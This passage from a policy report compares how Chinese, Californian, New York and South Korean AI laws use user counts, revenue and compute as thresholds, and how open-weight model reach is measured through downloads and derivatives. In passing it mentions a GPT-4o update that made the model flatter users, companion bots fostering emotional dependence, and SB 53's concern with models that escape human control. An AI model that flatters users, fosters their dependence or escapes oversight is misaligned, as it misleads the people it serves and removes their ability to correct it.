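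The measures don't say how soon after reaching the threshold a provider must report, although the 2018 provisions set a limit of 30 working days. The measures also set no higher threshold, so an app's growth from 100,000 active users to 10 million doesn't clearly require another assessment unless the authorities ask for one. Provincial offices review the reports every year. They can order a provider that hasn't done an assessment to complete one by a deadline, and they can inspect the provider on site.

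### App stores and fines

App stores must check whether a companion app has completed its safety assessment and filing. If it hasn't, the store must act, for example by refusing to list the app, attaching a warning or removing it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets the measures as requiring the first assessment before launch. Article 22 refers only to launching a service, but store checks before listing would have much the same effect.

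This makes the launch duty easier to enforce, because the CAC doesn't have to find every small developer itself. It helps less with the user threshold, because a store has download counts but may not have monthly active user counts, and it has no role when people use a companion through a website.

The authorities' power to close a service or stop it from growing is a greater threat to providers than the fines, which are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities start with a warning, public criticism or an order to fix the problem, and they can stop the service from registering new users. If the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. For an app with 100,000 active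 users, the maximum is two yuan per user. A large company would hardly notice a fine of this size, whereas a fine under the DSA can reach 6% of global turnover.

### The withdrawals of July 2026

Three of China's most popular AI apps had closed their agent features by the time the measures took effect on 15 July. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its feature on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed theirs on the day itself. On Doubao, users had been able to create characters with a name, a role and a voice, including a copy of their own voice.

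Doubao's notice mentioned only a product adjustment, but outside experts connected the closures to the new rules. *拟人化互动服务之变*, a newspaper report by 冯 (2026), quotes Tian Feng, the head of a research institute, who points to the user threshold. Apps as large as Doubao and Qwen pass it easily, and in Tian's view they would then have had unlimited responsibility for checking what their users had created. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, thinks the companies feared that an agent meant for work might drift into emotional companionship, and they had too many agents to check each one. According to 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, Xue Jun, another law professor, blames the cost of compliance and the vagueness of "emotional interaction".

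The threshold alone probably doesn't explain the closures. It may have been the clearest basis for requiring an assessment of features already online, but these companies can afford to write an assessment report. The permanent duties cost more and apply to services of any size. A provider must identify children, keep them away from virtual partners and relatives, remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user shows clear signs of suicidal behaviour. Doing this for millions of user-created characters would be difficult.

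Some smaller companion apps responded by requiring adults to prove their identity, and one suspended its whole service in May. Another added identity checks but still had sexualised characters in its public library after 15 July. Newspaper investigations and pressure from local officials had begun before the measures took effect, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the measures.

### Where the line around companions falls

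The user threshold applies only to services that count as human-like interaction, so a provider with hundreds of millions of users can still be outside it. *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”* (张, 2026), a commentary on the measures, asks whether it makes sense to draw the line by type of service when general chatbots such as ChatGPT can also cause emotional dependence. People already confide in ordinary assistants, and one that remembers a user's troubles and asks about them the next day might count as a companion for that user and as a work tool for everyone else.

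The measures also forbid providers to induce emotional dependence by pandering to users, but Zhang Linghan points out that there is no measurable standard for this or for when a person must step in. User counts are supposed to help enforce the rule, but a company with an exact count may still not know whether it is complying.

The measures also don't make clear enough whom they regulate, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), which proposes different duties for direct and indirect providers. If a small company runs a companion app on a large developer's model, the small company has the users and the age records, but perhaps only the developer can change how the model responds to someone in distress.

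### Duties at launch and duties that grow

China's rules combine the two designs in different proportions:

| | 2018 provisions | 2023 generative AI measures | 2026 companion measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | Security report beforehand | Assessment and filing, with official tests in practice | Safety assessment |
| After growth | Assessment if users increase "markedly" and influence changes | No trigger of its own | Assessment at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users |
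| Time limit after growth | 30 working days | – | None stated |

A duty that applies at launch protects users from the start, however few there are. It also prevents disputes like Zalando's over which users count, and a company can't avoid it by reporting a low number. Chinese officials would have tried out a service like ChatGPT search before it had any users. The drawback is that every provider has to go through the procedure, including a start-up whose chatbot may never attract many users, and officials have to process hundreds of filings a year to cover the few dozen services that most people use.

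Growth triggers let a regulator concentrate on those few dozen. They take effect later, but by then the regulator has evidence from real use. The companion measures have some of the benefits of both approaches, and they give companies less reason than the DSA does to report a number just below the threshold. A Chinese companion app that reaches 100,000 active users must file one more report, rather than take on a whole new set of duties. The measures also require every provider's staff and content controls to match the size of its service, so the burden can increase gradually, without a particular number to stay below.

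Both kinds of trigger can miss a change in a service that is already large. When OpenAI's update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, ChatGPT was neither new nor approaching a threshold. China's rules do require a new assessment after a major change caused by new technology. But 汉坤 (2025), commenting on the draft companion measures, notes that "major change" is open to interpretation, while companies can easily tell when they launch a feature or pass a user threshold. A company might well decide that adjusting how it rewards a model's answers isn't new technology.

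### Content control and early access to models

Critics can point out that this system exists largely to control what people read and say. Creemers notes that the Chinese government counts the danger that online services might destabilise public opinion or help people mobilise as a cybersecurity issue. Under the 2023 measures, a chatbot's output must reflect "core socialist values". Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security was the main concern in the official tests, and the list of blocked keywords that companies must submit is consistent with that. It makes sense for a government with this aim to use influence over the public as a trigger for regulation, and to see even a small chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects as a problem, whether or not it harms anyone.

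A successful filing is therefore weak evidence of safety, as most AI researchers use the word. A model could refuse every politically sensitive question and still give bad advice to someone in a crisis, or help with a cyberattack. The companion measures are closer to ordinary consumer protection, since many of their duties concern suicide, dependence, children and elderly people. However, they include the same political content rules.

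The other view is that the procedure gives Chinese regulators access to a model before release and the power to delay it, which regulators elsewhere often lack. Bit Wise describes the procedure as a tool for social control now that could later help govern the risks of frontier AI. This argument is reasonable, since provincial offices already receive test accounts and companies already expect to retrain a model when officials object. But to look for dangerous capabilities, the CAC would need different test questions and people who could judge the answers. It would also have to review models that developers use only internally, which the filing rules do not cover.

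## User counts and revenue in the laws of California, New York and South Korea

In California, New York and South Korea, unlike in China, a company can normally open a chatbot to the public without officials testing it first. The AI laws there put duties directly on companies, and they treat size in different ways:

| Law | What brings a company under it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
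| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | A generative AI system with over 1 million monthly visitors or users | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Offering a companion chatbot, at any size | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
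| New York's RAISE Act | The same two figures as SB 53 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (domestic representative) | For foreign companies, enough revenue or enough daily users | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

### One million monthly users in California

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system with more than 1 million visitors or users a month, if the public can use it in California. The provider must offer a free tool that checks whether its system made or altered an image, video or audio clip. It must also embed a hidden marker in what the system produces and let users add a visible label. If the provider licenses the system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the markers working, however few users that company has.

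Text systems count as generative AI under the Act, but the duties cover only images, video and audio, as TechInformed explains. A text-only chatbot could have 100 million users and still have no duties under the Act.

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start by seven months and added a second threshold. From 1 January 2027, according to Orrick (2025), the law will also cover large online platforms, meaning social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and standalone search engines with more than 2 million unique monthly users. They will have to check files for markers and show users what they find. The amendment also imposes duties on sites of any size that host generative AI systems for download.

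The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year would therefore cost about $1.8 million.

### What the million leaves undefined

The Act doesn't specify where the million people must be. It mentions California only in describing where the system is accessible, so on a plain reading an app with 1.1 million users in Brazil and 500 in California qualifies. If only Californians counted, the threshold would be about 2.5% of the state's population, and far fewer companies would reach it.

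The period for counting users is also unclear. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *CA SB942* used an average over the preceding 12 months, but the final law only says "monthly". Suppose an image generator has 3 million users in one month and 200,000 in each of the other eleven. Its average is about 433,000, so the earlier version would not have covered it. Under the final wording it seems to qualify for one month, and the Act doesn't specify whether it stops qualifying in the next. The platform threshold mentions the preceding 12 months, but not whether a platform has to exceed 2 million users in every month, in one month or on average.

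The platform threshold counts "unique" users, but the threshold for AI systems omits that word, so a company could read it as counting someone who visits from a phone and a laptop twice. "Visitors" might include people who open the website and leave without generating anything. The count is per system, so a company with two image generators could have 900,000 users on each and stay below the one-million threshold, unless the two are one system with two names. If another company builds the system into its own app, the Act doesn't specify whether the app's users count towards the original provider's total.

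Most of these questions also came up under the DSA, but that law makes companies publish their user numbers. California's doesn't, so an enforcer would have to find out a provider's user count before bringing a case. OpenAI and Google pass the threshold on any reading, so the uncertainty matters only for a start-up with around a million users, which may find it cheaper to add the markers than to pay a lawyer to interpret "monthly".

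The definition may change. TechInformed reported that legislators were already considering changes to several of the Act's requirements. In its analysis of one 2026 bill, SB 1000, the California State Assembly repeats the million-user definition without an averaging period.

### Companion chatbots: no minimum size

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has no user threshold and covers the conversations that the AI Transparency Act leaves out. It applies to an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that a company uses only for purposes such as customer service, and video game characters that can discuss only the game.

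An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It can't run the chatbot without a published procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, and the procedure must include referring users to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

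An app with 300 users has the same duties as one with 30 million. This suits a product that may be very dangerous to each user and whose main precautions cost little. A two-person start-up can write a crisis procedure in a few days, though it may struggle to check whether the chatbot follows it. China's companion rules also apply at launch, but they require a second assessment once an app has enough users.

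Under SB 243, an operator's potential liability still grows with its audience, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a fault injures ten people, the operator risks at least $10,000, and if it injures 10,000 people, at least $10 million. Nobody has to decide who counts as a monthly user. But people have to be hurt first, and they have to know that they can sue.

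As with China's companion rules, the difficult cases are general assistants that some people use as companions.

### Compute joined to revenue: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

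The law applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different second condition. As signed in December 2025, it covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced this with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and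 $3 million for later ones. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 word for word. Under the two laws, revenue decides the following:

| Duty or consequence | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
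| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | No | Yes |
| Report to the state on risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Declare its owners and pay a supervision fee (New York only) | No | Yes |
| Face the laws' civil penalties for breaking these rules | No | Yes |

The last row weakens the first three. A small frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but neither law lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty if it hides the incident. California does protect whistleblowers at every frontier developer and lets them sue an employer that retaliates.

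The duty to follow a published framework has already led to a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. As of early December, California does not appear to have brought a case.

New York's Act requires large developers to cover the cost of supervision in "pro rata shares", but doesn't say whether the shares depend on revenue, users or the number of models. A similar question arose in Meta's and TikTok's cases against the European Commission. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will run the system, does have clear authority to settle it in regulations.

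### Affiliates and a laboratory with little revenue

An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The laws count all revenue of the developer and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. A carmaker with sales of $50 billion would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a model above 10^26 operations, even if the model earned no revenue.

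Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at the optimistic price that Heim and Koessler use. It earns $40 million a year from a small API business, and only its founders control it.

The laboratory is a frontier developer under both states' laws, but not a large one. When it releases the model, it has to publish facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. It doesn't have to say whether it tested the model for help with biological weapons. Under the original RAISE Act, its $140 million of compute would have put it in the stricter class.

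If a company with $10 billion in revenue bought 51% of the laboratory, the laboratory would become large at once, because its new parent's revenue for the previous year would be added to its own. A 20% stake probably wouldn't have this effect, even if it came with billions of dollars and a contract for chips. Neither law defines control, so an investor with a minority stake and unusual voting rights could be hard to classify. If the laboratory stayed independent and its own revenue rose to $700 million in 2027, it would become large in January 2028.

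So the revenue condition excludes well-funded start-ups, non-profit laboratories and companies that give their models away, as long as no rich company controls them. The best-known developers still meet it. Anthropic, for example, reported revenue of $16.3 billion in its stock-market filing, over 30 times the floor.

High revenue alone doesn't bring a company under these laws either. A company with $10 billion in revenue and 200 million users has no duties under SB 53 if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. California and New York apply their revenue tests only to developers that already meet the compute threshold, so their laws don't cover the popular but less advanced models that worry Röttger and colleagues.

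### South Korea's domestic representative

In South Korea's AI Basic Act, revenue and user numbers work as alternatives. Article 36 requires some foreign AI companies with no address or office in the country to appoint a representative there. Under the Act's enforcement decree, a company must do so if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
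- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

Each condition covers companies that the others miss. A free companion app with 1.2 million daily Korean users and no income meets the third condition. A foreign company that sells software to 50 Korean banks may have only a few thousand users, but it meets the second if the banks pay it 12 billion won.

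A daily average gives a much lower number than a monthly count. If 4 million Koreans use an app each month and each opens it on six days out of 30, it averages 800,000 users a day and stays below Korea's threshold. The same app would have four times as many monthly users as California's Act requires. A daily threshold is more likely to cover services that people use habitually, which is sensible if the concern is dependence, but less so if a single bad answer can cause harm.

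Crossing a threshold barely changes how the company must treat its users. The Act's duties to label AI-generated content and to manage risks in "high-impact" areas such as healthcare don't depend on these figures, and its safety duties for the most advanced models start at 10^26 operations of compute. The representative submits the results of safety measures, asks the science ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps keep the required documents accurate. The foreign company is responsible if the representative breaks the law in this role.

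The duty exists because officials have trouble questioning or fining a company that has nobody in the country. They most need a contact for companies that do a lot of business there. Because the duty is light, a mistake in the count does little harm. A company wrongly counted as below the threshold still has its other duties, though officials will find them harder to enforce. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

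### What revenue measures

Revenue has a big advantage over a user count because companies calculate it anyway and auditors often check it. Companies also have reasons not to understate their revenue. A start-up that reports $490 million instead of $510 million has to explain the lower figure to its investors, while a platform may lose nothing by reporting too few users under the DSA.

Revenue can still be disputed. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud marketplace, which keeps 20%. Depending on the contract and the accounting rules, the developer may record $600 million or $480 million, and only the first figure is above the floor in California and New York. Neither law defines "gross revenues". Outsiders may also be unable to check the figure, because private companies usually don't have to publish their accounts.

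Revenue is also a fair guide to which companies can afford to comply. If a safety framework and the staff to carry it out cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of $500 million in revenue but 20% of $10 million. Revenue is a weaker guide for AI start-ups, which often pay their bills with investors' money. SB 53 says that its definition of a large developer should cover "well-resourced" ones, which surely includes a laboratory with $3 billion in the bank, even if its revenue is small.

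Revenue is a much worse measure of risk. A developer charging $20 a month reaches $500 million in annual revenue with about 2.1 million subscribers. It could also reach that total with 50 corporate contracts worth $10 million a year each, and a developer with 50 million people on a free app could fall short of it. The danger of a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't depend on any of these figures.

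### Whether revenue floors exempt risky newcomers

Critics of revenue floors can argue that a newcomer may be more dangerous than an established company. The newcomer may have fewer safety staff and less of a reputation to protect, and it may need an impressive release before its money runs out. The California Legislature partly concedes the point in SB 53's findings, where it says that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this may require more legislation.

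The case for the floor is that a law should start with the companies most likely to be at the frontier and avoid burdening those behind it. The findings state this aim. The California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, so the state should get some warning if one of their models causes serious harm.

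The compute threshold weakens this defence. A small company that can't afford a safety framework will rarely train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which costs around $70 million even at Heim and Koessler's price. The revenue floor therefore mostly helps companies that have a lot of money and few sales. New York's original test of $100 million in compute spending would have covered many of them. Spending is harder to verify than revenue, because developers get discounts and share chips between projects, but it shows more directly whether a company can pay for safety work. A law could also cover developers that meet either the spending or the revenue test, much as South Korea does with revenue and users.

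California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider how far in advance developers can tell that they will qualify, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. A revenue test is simple but harder to apply in advance, because a laboratory about to start training a model may not know what it will earn by the time it releases the model.

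### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override the state laws before much of this is settled. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act.

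In June 2026, a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives proposed to block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. It would set national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such a federal law could replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act and still keep a size test.

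Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. Congress does not appear to have passed any law overriding these four state laws by early December. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

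## Downloads and derivatives as measures of open-weight reach

A company that gives its models away may earn too little to meet the revenue tests in California and New York. It also can't count most of its users, because anyone can copy an open-weight model's files, run them on their own servers, sell access to them, or publish an altered version without telling the developer.

The usual substitute for user numbers is the number of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models. That number is easy to find, but most of the requests counted come from software.

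### What Hugging Face counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face may contain dozens of files. To avoid counting one download many times, the platform counts only requests for certain files, by default a small settings file called config.json, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. Every request for that file counts, so a program can raise a model's download count without downloading the model. Even a HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without fetching it, is counted.

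Hugging Face counts downloads differently for GGUF, a file format that people often use to run models on their own computers. It counts every GGUF file, so someone who downloads a folder with eight compressed versions of a model adds eight downloads.

The standard figure covers only the last 30 days, as a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics* notes. A separate all-time figure should never fall, but a user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that it sometimes does. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* states that downloads are "not deduplicated by user", so neither figure counts people. It also says that publishers can pay for anonymised logs of individual requests. A developer can use these logs to count the separate downloaders from its own pages, but not to find out what they did next.

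If one programmer's software requests config.json 20 times a day, it adds 600 downloads a month, while a cloud company that keeps its own copy adds only one download, however many people it serves.

Download counts often overstate or understate how much a model is used. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, downloads the old model OPT-125M whenever its developers run their automatic tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, warn that counts can also miss use, because cloud services may keep their own copies and many people download from other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

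### What researchers have found in the data

The most careful study of Hugging Face is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers work at the company, and the team used its internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

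Raw download counts are far higher. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps search software compare the meaning of texts, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's August report. That is 70% of the total Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years. The platform has grown since their count, but repeated automatic requests probably explain much of the difference.

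Longpre and colleagues often count only the downloads a model gets in its first year, because old software keeps requesting old models automatically. This makes trends clearer, but a regulator couldn't rely on it, since it also excludes downloads of some older models that people still use.

Downloads are also very concentrated. In the study, 2,875 models, or about 0.3% of the sample, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. The AI Wire reports that by August 2026, 1.5% of the platform's model pages had 99.2% of downloads. Models with under a billion parameters had 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion had 1%. A regulator working down the list from the most downloaded model would find many tools like all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which can't hold a conversation, before reaching a leading chatbot model.

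Chinese developers have overtaken American ones in downloads, though the size of their lead depends on the method. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent language models and credit each download to the country where the model's developer has its headquarters. By March 2026 they counted 1.15 billion downloads for China, or about 56% of their total, and 723 million for the United States. Longpre and colleagues put China's share at 17.1% and America's at 15.8% for models created in the year to August 2025. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Most of the remaining difference arises because Longpre and colleagues include image generators and other kinds of model, and count individuals and online communities separately from countries.

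### Derivatives and family trees

Many downloads are of derivative models, made by training, compressing or merging existing ones. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced their family trees. Some models have very many direct descendants, and some trees run for many generations. Models in the same family resemble one another significantly, so a slant or fault in the original may survive in its descendants. This is a reason to count a family's users together. But people often make derivatives to change how a model behaves, so a regulator couldn't assume that every descendant shares a given fault.

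Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives. The platform's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. People outside Alibaba make nearly all of them. Of 28,531 GGUF versions, Alibaba's team published only 54. If the team looked only at its own pages, it would miss 99.8% of these versions, although many probably have few downloads.

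Longpre and colleagues point out that an analyst can validly credit a derivative's downloads either to whoever made it or to the developer of the original. The choice can matter a lot for a model such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on answers from its own R1 model. It had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, which a regulator could count towards Qwen's reach, DeepSeek's or both.

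For legal purposes, the best test of whether a derivative's users should count towards the original model's total is probably how similarly the two models behave. A compressed copy usually gives similar answers to the original, so its users should count. The case for counting users is much weaker when a company does most of the training itself. An employee of the coding-tool company Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind its model came from the base, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied (2026), so the number of Cursor users may be a poor measure of Kimi's reach.

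### Qwen and DeepSeek by different measures

In August 2026, Alibaba said that Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads. Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion so far that year, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count.

Both download figures could be right. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Alibaba's total includes other platforms, such as ModelScope, and describes the 3 billion downloads as cumulative. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) instead gives the period as the past six months. A law that used downloads as a trigger would have to specify both the platforms and the period.

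Qwen is well ahead of Google and Meta on any of these figures. But whether it has more reach than DeepSeek depends on the measure:

| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of main language models (Lambert and Brand) | 942.1 million by March 2026 | 128.2 million by January 2026 |
| Share of downloads of new models, with repeats removed, in the year to August 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | 4.6% | 9.6% |
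| Share of new derivatives in February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 69% | 20% at most |
| Share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | About 14% at most | 31% |

The two upper limits come from subtracting other developers' published shares. On OpenRouter, for example, Chinese models had 72.7% of the tokens. DeepSeek accounted for 31.1 percentage points of that and Xiaomi for 27.2, which leaves at most 14.4 for Qwen.

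Qwen's lead in downloads comes mainly from small models, which are cheap to run and which programmers often use in automated tests. DeepSeek is known for a few very large models. Its R1 model has 671 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer, so most people presumably use it through a hosting service, which may download the model once and then process billions of tokens.

The OpenRouter figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so they undercount a developer like Alibaba, whose users are spread over many models. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter an unreliable measure of use because its users and its choice of models are limited.

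Download and derivative counts don't measure how many people use a model. Alibaba can count the users of its Qwen app, but the app may run models that the company hasn't published, and the count leaves out everyone who uses Qwen elsewhere.

Lambert and Brand also propose a fairer way to compare downloads, the Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth most-downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8 at 30 days because it had 2.4 million downloads, while the tenth-placed model in its class had 500,000 at that age. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 throughout, although it had 16 million downloads by May 2026. The metric corrects for the advantage of small models and shows which large ones are unusually popular, but it can't show how many people use a model.

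### Whether a law could use download counts

Röttger and colleagues object that download counts don't show how many people in the EU use a model in a given period, or when that number rises above a threshold or falls back below it.

The public figures don't show how many downloads come from the EU. Hugging Face could presumably estimate this from its own logs, but the result would show where the downloading computers are, which may not be where the model's users are. For example, a German company might run a model for German customers on a server in Virginia.

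The objection about decline is only partly right, because a fall in a model's 30-day download figure is weak evidence of a fall in use. The figure falls when fewer programs request the model. But a hospital that downloaded a model in 2024 may use it every day without requesting it again, and automatic tests keep requesting models that nobody uses.

Röttger and colleagues also say that some public measures, such as forum activity and social media mentions, are easy to manipulate. Downloads look just as vulnerable, because a HEAD request is enough to register one. A script that sent ten requests a second would add about 26 million downloads a month, unless the platform noticed and removed them. Developers currently want high numbers, but if downloads triggered legal duties, they would have a reason to spread a model over several platforms, and their competitors would have a reason to inflate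 its count.

Downloads might still help a regulator decide which models to investigate. Lambert and Brand find that the available data on use correlates strongly with downloads and shows the same trends. But there are large exceptions. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter by January without a matching number of downloads, so a regulator that looked only at Hugging Face downloads would have missed it.

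### What reports from hosts would miss

Röttger and colleagues would instead have large hosts report how many people use each model. A cloud company that downloads a model once would then be counted by its users, not by its single download. This approach also works without the developer's cooperation, which matters when the developer is abroad or no longer exists.

Derivatives make hosts' reports of user numbers harder to add up. Suppose three hosts each offer a customised version of the same Qwen model, under three different names, to 2 million people. The regulator would see three models with 2 million users each and might not realise that 6 million people use versions of one model. To prevent this, hosts would also have to name the original model. Hugging Face has a label for this, but its records often left out where models came from, so Longpre and colleagues hired people to check.

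No one seems to have measured how many people run models at home for themselves, a group the proposal leaves out, but there are signs that the number is growing. The LM Studio community, which repackages models so that people can run them on their own computers, had 16.4% of the downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, more than DeepSeek or any other publisher. The number of pages offering GGUF files grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026. These figures count downloads and files, and a small group of enthusiasts who try every new model could account for many of them.

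Apps that contain a model could be a larger gap. A note-taking app with 10 million users in the EU might include a small Qwen model that runs on each person's phone, so no host would have a log of requests. The app's maker would know how many people installed it, but perhaps not how many use the AI feature. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.8-27B can run on a laptop once compressed, so it could become common for apps to include fairly capable models too. A regulator could require app makers to report active users of the feature, but they would then need to collect data that on-device AI otherwise lets them avoid collecting.

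Reports would also omit organisations with few users. In 2026, after leading closed models had refused to help, Hugging Face staff analysed an attack on the company using a compressed version of the open model GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own servers. Such work may be important, but it would hardly change a user count.

### User limits in model licences

Some developers already set user thresholds in their model licences. Meta's Llama licence allows free commercial use by organisations with fewer than 700 million monthly active users, according to Forkast. The limit applies to the organisation's total users, not to the number who use Llama. A social network with 800 million users would therefore need Meta's permission even if only 50 of its engineers used the model, while twenty companies with 100 million users each could build it into all their products without permission.

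Moonshot AI's licences have become stricter. Its Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 only required very large products to display the model's name. Willison (2026) noted that the licence for Kimi K3, released a year later, goes further. Moonshot AI now sets two kinds of condition:

- A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months.
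- A product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

The first condition affects far more companies than its wording might suggest, because it counts all revenue, not only revenue from K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the revenue threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. This could help a regulator, because Moonshot should end up with contracts with most of the large hosts that offer K3 and could ask them for user numbers.

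Alibaba planned to make the biggest commercial users of its next open model negotiate an agreement first, according to TNW's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model*. Its largest Qwen3.8 model came with licensing limits, but the 27-billion-parameter version has a standard permissive licence. DeepSeek's licence is royalty-free and irrevocable, so DeepSeek couldn't use a licence to demand anything from companies that already have its models.

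Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company complies. Cursor reportedly passed $1 billion in annual revenue in November 2025, or about $83 million a month, which is about four times the level at which the Kimi licence requires a product to display the model's name. In March 2026 it emerged that Cursor had built its model on Kimi K2.5, and some people asked why the name didn't appear. Willison records Moonshot's statement that Cursor was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised partnership. So the case didn't lead to enforcement, and it is unclear whether Moonshot would act against a company without such a deal. Developers may also settle these matters privately.

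A licence is a poor substitute for a law. The developer decides whether to enforce it, and may prefer doing business with a large company to suing it. The licence is usually meant to earn the developer money or credit, and a company that pays for permission can have as many users as it likes.

### Who should have the duties

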